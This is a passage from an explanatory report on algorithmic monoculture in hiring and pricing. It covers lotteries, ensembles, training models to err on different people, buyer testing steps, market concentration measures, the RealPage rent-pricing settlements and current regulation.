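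This narrower lottery sacrifices little quality, but it also does less to counter monoculture, because someone whom the shared algorithm badly underrates never enters the draw at any employer. A wider lottery would include that person but would reduce quality more.

An employer can check its choice by comparing the later performance of people chosen by lottery with that of people chosen by score. If the lottery group does much worse, the lottery is too wide. If every employer still rejects the same applicants, the lottery is too narrow or employers are using the same random draw.

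### Pooling several models

An ensemble is meant to reduce mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates whose true quality had a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate of a candidate's quality contained an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under ordinary monoculture, all firms shared one estimate of each candidate, and under polyculture each firm had its own. With an ensemble, all firms shared the average of those separate estimates. In every case, firms hired the best people with the ensemble, slightly worse people under polyculture, and worse still under ordinary monoculture.

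Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. With 25 firms, the error in the average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√25, or 0.1. Under polyculture the same 25 estimates exist, but each firm sees only one of them.

Real models often err together, and then averaging helps much less. If the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the average of n models has an error with standard deviation

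0.5 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a correlation of 0.5, pooling 25 models gives 0.36, slightly worse than pooling two independent ones.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that such an ensemble is practical. One employer's algorithm might use a personality test and another's social media profiles. A central developer would have to collect both, even though either may add little to the other. Pooling the judgments of hiring managers would mean asking every manager about every candidate, which defeats the purpose of having an algorithm.

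A cheaper method is to ask one model several times. In the fact-checking test by Pavlíček and colleagues, one model judged 186 of 300 claims correctly. When it read the evidence five times in different orders and its majority verdict was used, it judged 196 correctly.

If an ensemble is hardly more accurate than its best member, its members probably share their errors. Even a good ensemble produces a single judgment of each applicant. It underrates fewer people, but every employer that uses it underrates the same ones.

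### Keeping untried candidates in view

Shared information can also stop employers from learning about people they have rarely hired. Suppose the first few hires from a little-known college happen to do badly, although its graduates are the best available. Employers who share their records and always hire whoever looks best will stop hiring from the college and never discover their mistake. If employers keep separate records, some will probably have had better luck with its graduates and will keep hiring them.

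Hedden and Raghavan modeled this as a repeated choice between two options with unknown success rates. In simulations of 1,000 choices, the combined records pointed to the wrong option less often as the number of separate groups increased. They also proved that, over a long enough period, shared information points to the wrong option more often than separate information does.

The problem is smaller in hiring, because a person can take only one job, so firms must work their way down even a shared list. Hedden and Raghavan therefore ran another simulation, in which firms hired from 100 candidates over 200 rounds. Firms with separate initial information still made better hires than firms with a single shared estimate, and their final records identified the best candidates more accurately. An ensemble of all the initial information led to better hires than either, and identified the best candidates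 about as well as separate information did. The simulation assumed that every firm could see how every other firm's hires performed, which is rarely true of real employers.

A single algorithm can also be designed to explore by raising the scores of candidates whose estimates are uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of a Fortune 500 company's interview and hiring data in which this method selected a more demographically diverse group than choosing the candidates with the highest estimates. Employers who use it accept a weaker expected hire today in exchange for better information later, and they may not want to make that trade when the information mostly benefits others.

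### Training models to fail on different people

One vendor can also supply models that err differently, even with only one dataset. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how to train k models, one for each employer, so that they are rarely all wrong about the same person.

Their method needs a training procedure that makes random choices based on a number called the seed. The procedure must also be nearly replicable, meaning that if the vendor retrains with the same seed on a new dataset from the same population, the prediction for any given person stays the same with probability at least 1 − ρ. The vendor then trains k models on its one dataset, each with a new seed.

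Let q be the probability that a single model is wrong about a particular person, and suppose that q is below one half. For at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of the datasets the vendor might have drawn,

Pr(all k models are wrong about this person) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

If q is 0.1 and ρ is 0.01, the probability that five models all fail this person is at most 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If five employers shared one model, the probability would be 10%.

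Requiring consistency produces variety because, when changing the data hardly affects a prediction, mistakes must come mainly from the seed. Each seed has a usual prediction for the person, which is wrong for at most a fraction 2q of seeds. On a typical dataset, at most a further fraction √ρ of seeds depart from their usual prediction. A fresh seed therefore fails with probability at most 2q + √ρ, and k independent seeds all fail with probability at most (2q + √ρ)^k.

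The drawback of replicable training is that the amount of data it needs grows at least roughly in proportion to 1/ρ², which is 10,000 when ρ is 0.01. Cohen and colleagues say that splitting the data is usually more practical. If each of five models gets its own full-sized sample, the vendor needs five times as much data, and the probability that all five fail the person is q⁵. If the vendor cannot get more data, each model must learn from a smaller part and may be less accurate.

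Rerunning the training cannot add information that the data lacks. Suppose one in 1,000 good applicants has an unusual career path. A random sample of 1,000 good applicants has a 37% chance of including none of them, and all the models may then reject such applicants. With a sample of 5,000, the chance of including none falls below 1%.

A shared foundation model can also make the models' failures overlap again. If it represents some applicants badly, every model built on it may make errors on them, however many random seeds the vendor tries. The 2022 experiments with CLIP and RoBERTa suggest that the size of this effect depends on how developers adapt the foundation model.

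The guarantee is a mathematical result for yes-or-no predictions with a known right answer, and no one has yet tested it in hiring. A vendor could test the idea by training several versions of its model and counting the good applicants whom every version rejects. If that number barely falls as the vendor adds versions, the cause is probably the data or the foundation model.

### Giving applicants more than one route

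In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) argue that varied models are useful only if they open opportunities to more kinds of people. They take the term "bottleneck" from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who uses it for a decision point that people must pass to reach opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and if failing it rules a person out rather than just counting against them. Algorithmic pluralism is a state in which no set of algorithms forms a severe bottleneck.

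Employers can vary the parts of their models, the criteria, the steps in the process or the organizations that decide. Jain and colleagues value all of these as a means of giving people with different skills and histories several chances at opportunities they care about. They imagine a society in which a single algorithm grants a good life to 99% of people and leaves out a different 1% each year, so nobody stays shut out. A society with many models that all favor the same small group would be worse.

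An employer might therefore add a new source of information about applicants instead of another model. If every screening product lowers applicants' scores for gaps in employment, a new model may do the same, but a form on which applicants can explain that they were ill or caring for a child gives them another way to pass. In the pymetrics case, every model used the same game results. A work sample would have given applicants who played badly another chance, while another model using the same results might not have.

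A second route for applicants takes staff time, and the employer must check that it predicts good work. Jain and colleagues argue for such routes but do not test them. A route offers no real alternative if almost nobody who takes it gets an interview, or if its result only becomes an input to the score that had already ruled the applicant out.

### Steps for a buyer

Suppose an employer's rivals all use model A, and the employer is choosing between models B and C. It tests all three on 1,000 past applicants known to be good at the job. Model A wrongly rejects 200 of them.

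| | Wrongly rejects | Rejected by A as well | Overlap if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 180 | 150 | 36 |
| Model C | 220 | 60 | 44 |

Model B looks better on its own, but it accepts only 50 of the good applicants whom the rivals reject. Model C accepts 140 of them, and the employer would face less competition for these people. However, the employer would wrongly reject 40 more good applicants with model C than with model B.

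A buyer can make this comparison in four steps:

1. Collect past cases with reliable outcomes. Include some people whom the current screen would have rejected, since records of existing staff leave them out. Hiring a few people by lot is one way to find such cases.
2. Run every candidate model on the same cases, with the cutoff the employer would really use.
3. For each pair of models, count the good applicants whom both reject, and compare the count with the independence baseline. Check whether those applicants are simply hard to assess.
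4. Among the models that are accurate enough, choose the one that shares the fewest mistakes with those already in use. If they all reject the same people, spend the money on a different kind of assessment instead.

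## What competition policy can and cannot do

An employer that tests models for shared errors can still choose only among the models that vendors sell, and it need not care what happens to the applicants it rejects. Creel and Hellman therefore consider government action. They think the simplest remedy would be to ban one company, or one company's algorithms, from dominating a whole sector of hiring or lending.

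Their reasons concern how exclusion affects a person's life. An employer can usually defend a screening tool by showing that it helps the company hire well, and Creel and Hellman accept that defense from a single employer. But when one tool keeps someone out of most jobs in a sector, they doubt that the companies' interests can justify the exclusion, even if the tool is accurate. The harm grows with the number of employers that use the tool and the importance of what people lose, so the proposal covers jobs and loans.

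The proposal goes further than US antitrust law, which lets a company keep a monopoly it won by selling a better product. It would also need a definition of dominance, which Creel and Hellman do not give. Bommasani and colleagues report that over 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from the vendor HireVue by May 2023. But that figure doesn't show what share of applicants HireVue screens, or whether its clients use the same model.

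Breaking up a dominant vendor might also change little if its successors train on the same data, as Creel and Hellman acknowledge. Image classifiers from competing teams make similar odd mistakes because they all learned from ImageNet, a database of 14 million labeled pictures. They can mistake a squirrel on a wet stone for a sea lion because they rely so heavily on background texture. In medicine, developers of deep-learning tools have drawn their patient data disproportionately from California, Massachusetts and New York. Laws can narrow the choice further by limiting the data that lenders and employers may use.

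Creel and Hellman therefore give more space to a technical remedy that would work even with a single vendor. The vendor keeps several models of about equal accuracy and picks one at random for each decision. Suppose one model wrongly rejects Juan and another wrongly rejects Alice. If five employers each draw one of the two models, the chance that all five reject Alice is 1 in 32, or about 3%. The method does not help an applicant whom every model rejects.

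### Why market share is a poor guide

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares. A market split equally among four vendors has an HHI of 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a monopoly has an HHI of 100², or 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

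The index can be calculated for vendors or for the foundation models beneath them, and the two scores can differ greatly. Suppose four employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and each uses a different model. The table shows the share of good applicants whom all four reject when the employers' errors are fully independent and when they are identical.

| Market | HHI of vendors | HHI of foundation models | Rejected by all four |
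|---|---|---|---|
| Four vendors, four foundation models, independent errors | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.16% |
| Four vendors, one foundation model, identical errors | 2,500 | 10,000 | 20% |
| One vendor, four foundation models, independent errors | 10,000 | 2,500 | 0.16% |
| One vendor, one foundation model, independent errors | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.16% |

The first two markets have the same vendor score, although systemic rejection is 125 times as common in the second. A high score for foundation models doesn't prove that errors coincide either. The last row is an extreme case, but sharing a foundation model did not reliably homogenize outcomes in the 2022 experiments. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that measures of market concentration are valuable for other purposes but cannot accurately measure systemic rejection.

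### What each policy would fix

Merger control can stop the number of independent suppliers from shrinking. Such mergers have happened in hiring, where HireVue acquired its rival Modern Hire and another company bought pymetrics in 2022. If two of four equal vendors merge, the HHI rises from 2,500 to 3,750. The effect on shared mistakes depends on what the merged company does with its two models. If it keeps both, applicants face the same variety of judgments as before, but if it retires one, half the market shares a model. An authority could test how far the two models' errors overlap and, if the errors differ, make the company keep both models or sell one. Merger control also preserves alternatives in case of an outage, but it does not apply to a vendor that became dominant by winning customers.

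Governments can also split their purchases among vendors. Eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used HireVue's algorithms in 2023, so a long outage could have delayed hiring at all eight. Contracts with several vendors would limit that damage. To reduce shared mistakes as well, agencies would have to test the products for overlapping errors, as a private buyer would.

Easier switching helps most after a shock. If a credit model starts to fail in a recession, a lender with a short contract and portable records can move to a model that performs better. In normal times, easier switching may reduce diversity, because every client can move to whichever product has the best reputation.

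A second vendor on standby protects only against outages, since its model makes no decisions while the first vendor's is working. If each vendor is down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. The benefit disappears if both run on the same cloud service or call the same foundation model over the internet.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and adapt, make it cheaper to become a vendor. They also let a vendor keep working when the original developer's service is down. But if most new vendors adapt the same popular model, their products may share weaknesses even though the market has more suppliers. Policies that give small companies access to a common dataset have the same problem. Creel and Hellman observe that cheap, widely available data pushes companies toward standardization, because they use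 it instead of collecting their own.

If vendors disclosed which foundation model, training data and outside assessments they use, buyers and regulators could find these hidden links more easily. Disclosure would not make the products more different, but it would identify those that might fail together in a shock or an outage, and pairs worth testing for shared mistakes.

### The cost of keeping several suppliers

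A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. Software markets have some features of a natural monopoly because software is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. If a model costs $10 million to build and almost nothing to copy, four vendors spend $40 million on what one could provide for $10 million. Their models may also be weaker if each vendor has fewer clients and less training data.

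The need for data can also limit model diversity within a single employer. Pymetrics needed at least 50 current employees in a role to train a model, so an employer with 60 in that role could not give two such vendors separate groups. It could send the same 60 people to both, but the two models would then share training data.

Auditing also becomes harder when firms use many algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when everyone's prospects depend on a single algorithm. With many, the result also depends on how their rankings interact and on which firm hires first. A regulator that finds one supplier much cheaper or more accurate could therefore leave it in place and require it to offer several models that fail on different people.

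### Whether markets would supply diversity unaided

In hiring, an employer can gain from a model that finds good candidates its rivals have missed, and the option to seek independent information limits the loss from sharing an algorithm. Sellers may have the opposite incentive. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two firms that sell identical goods. Each firm uses an algorithm to predict whether a customer would pay the full price, and offers a discount to those it predicts would not. A customer wrongly denied the discount by one firm can buy from the other, but if both firms make the same mistake, neither loses the customer to its rival.

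Jo and colleagues prove that when two firms both follow their algorithms, customers are worse off the more the algorithms' errors correlate. They also prove that the firms can earn more from correlated algorithms than from more accurate independent ones.

For example, suppose the full price is $3, the discounted price is $1, and the goods cost nothing to supply. Three quarters of customers would pay $3 if they had to, and the rest would pay only $1. When the two firms offer different prices, 10% of the customers who would pay $3 buy at the higher price because they do not compare. The firms can share an algorithm that classifies 60% of customers correctly, or use separate ones that each classify 70% correctly and err independently.

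| | Shared algorithm, 60% accurate | Separate algorithms, 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's profit per customer in the market | $0.90 | $0.89 |
| Customers willing to pay $3 who do pay it | 60% | 53% |
| Customers willing to pay only $1 who get no discount from either firm | 40% | 9% |

The firms earn slightly more with the worse algorithm. Among customers who can pay only $1, it also more than quadruples the share whom both firms price out, which is the pricing equivalent of systemic rejection.

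Firms gain from correlation only if enough customers compare prices, because otherwise a rival's discount does them little harm. For two algorithms of equal accuracy, Jo and colleagues show that firms prefer correlation when the share of customers who ignore a rival's discount is below

(Rθ − 1) / (2θ(R − 1))

Here R is the profit at the full price divided by the profit at the discounted price, and θ is the share of customers willing to pay the full price. In the example, R is 3 and θ is 0.75, so the limit is about 42%.

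Jo and colleagues then trained real models on California census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, as a stand-in for willingness to pay. Two simulated firms each chose between a random forest, which was more accurate, and logistic regression, a simpler method whose errors were more alike across firms. In some settings, both firms earned more when both chose the simpler method, and neither could earn more by switching alone. The experiment shows that the incentive can arise with ordinary models, but not that real sellers act on it. The result is about prices, though employers that used a common algorithm to set wages might have a similar incentive.

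Markets can also undo some of the concentration that similar algorithms cause. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which language models acted for 50 shippers. Each day for 30 days, every shipper ranked three of 20 carriers. Carriers had limited capacity, and their prices rose when demand exceeded it.

On the first day, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on average. By the end of the month, the top three carriers' share had fallen to 42%, whereas it would have been 18% if shippers had chosen at random. Full carriers turned loads away, so shippers had to try others, including new carriers with no ratings. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices adjust more slowly, the first favorite took longer to lose its lead but ended with a similar share. They infer that capacity limits caused choices to spread across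 carriers and that prices affected how quickly this happened. Shippers bore the cost, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit and their net gain halved.

Using a mix of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lowered the top three carriers' final share from 46% to 41%, but five runs were too few to rule out chance. Showing shippers how much capacity each carrier had left lowered the share to 29% and doubled the shippers' net gain. On the first day, it cut the HHI of shippers' choices from about 3,100 to 1,100. Baek and colleagues want hiring platforms to give employers similar information, namely how many rivals are interviewing each applicant.

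All the simulated shippers used the same instructions apart from their stated priorities, so the experiment is a weak test of systems that different companies design independently. It also differs from hiring, because a full carrier must turn shippers away, which gives other carriers a chance. An employer that can fill its interview list with people above its cutoff has no comparable reason to consider anyone below it.

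### Competitors that share a pricing algorithm

US law forbids competitors to agree on prices. It generally allows them to arrive at the same prices independently, unless other evidence points to an agreement. Jo and colleagues suggest that such evidence could include a firm choosing a less accurate model because it matches a rival's. They also warn that a firm could announce which model it has chosen as an invitation to collude. Rules on component disclosure should therefore have firms give the information to regulators and buyers in confidence, at least where the algorithms set prices.

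The best-known case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued the company in 2024, alleging that it used competing landlords' confidential data to align their rents. RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the terms bar the software from using competitors' nonpublic data to calculate rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and it must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.

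A judge approved the settlement in 2026, but WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's own case was continuing. Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. A federal court approved settlements of nearly $360 million in those cases, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

California and New York passed laws on shared pricing algorithms in 2025. California forbids companies to use a shared pricing algorithm that draws on competitors' data as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also forbids them to coerce others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. New York forbids landlords to set rents with software that coordinates rents among them.

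These rules restrict data exchange and price coordination, but they do not require competitors to use different algorithms. The law firm Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* points out that RealPage can go on selling its pricing tools to competing landlords. Such rules would barely restrict a hiring vendor that keeps each client's data separate and plays no part in setting wages, even if the vendor wrongly rejected the same applicants for every client.

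### What regulators ask for now

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. The committee planned to monitor the risk but did not tell lenders to use different models.

The European Union's AI Act probably classes hiring systems as high-risk, which would subject them to duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Bommasani and colleagues say these duties begin on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so vendors and employers will need to check which date applies. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, which would help in an outage.

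New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but researchers have found that employers often decide for themselves that the law does not cover them. The city's guidance also appears to let auditors pool data from many employers. Because pooling hid adverse impact in the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues recommend auditing each position separately.

None of these laws or warnings requires model diversity. US employment regulators do not collect the data they would need to detect a lack of it. They gather anonymous totals from each employer, which cannot show that several employers rejected the same person. Discrimination law also gives them no authority over rejections unrelated to a protected trait such as race, sex or age.

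Bommasani and colleagues recommend that agencies find out how common algorithmic monoculture is and use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, which can be used to track an applicant across employers. If privacy concerns prevent linking records, surveys of how long people search for work could give a rougher indication.

Bommasani and colleagues also ask legislators to consider requiring vendors to open their data to independent researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires this of online platforms with at least 45 million EU users. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily and had no power to edit or veto the study. Bommasani and colleagues expect few other vendors to follow without a legal duty, and they fear that their findings may make vendors less willing to share.
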